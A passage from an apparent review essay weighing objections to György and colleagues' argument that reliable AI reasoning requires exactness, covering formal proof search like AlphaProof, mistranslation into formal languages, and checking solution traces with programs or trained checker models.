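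That last argument is reasonable for research, since a method that aims at exactness may produce better models either way. It is less convincing alongside their argument that safety requires exactness. Even if a model is exact, an operator who cannot distinguish it from one that fails on a few unknown inputs has no more assurance than before.

A third objection is that a conventional program could do the reasoning. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, uses learning to guide a search for formal proofs. If the learned part does badly, the search takes longer, but the system does not produce an incorrect proof. György and colleagues agree that this works when the problem is already in a formal language. Otherwise, a learned system has to translate it first, and a valid proof of a mistranslated problem may not solve the original problem. They cite a theorem-proving project from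 2025 whose translations were correct 76% of the time on problems like those it had trained on and 46% on others. Newer translators may be better, but the whole system would still be exact only if the translation were exact.

Traces allow a compromise between learning and formal proof, because checking a solution can be easier than finding one. For SimpleLogic, a short program could confirm that each step uses a listed rule whose conditions hold and, if the answer is "false", that no further rule applies. The system would reject a faulty trace instead of giving a wrong answer. This doesn't help on SimpleLogic, where a short program can also solve the problem, but it could help where solutions are hard to find. For problems in ordinary language, György and colleagues suggest training a second model to check the answers, and think this may be easier than training one to solve the problem in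 a single step. But the checker could learn shortcuts too, so it would guarantee correct answers only if it never accepted a wrong one.
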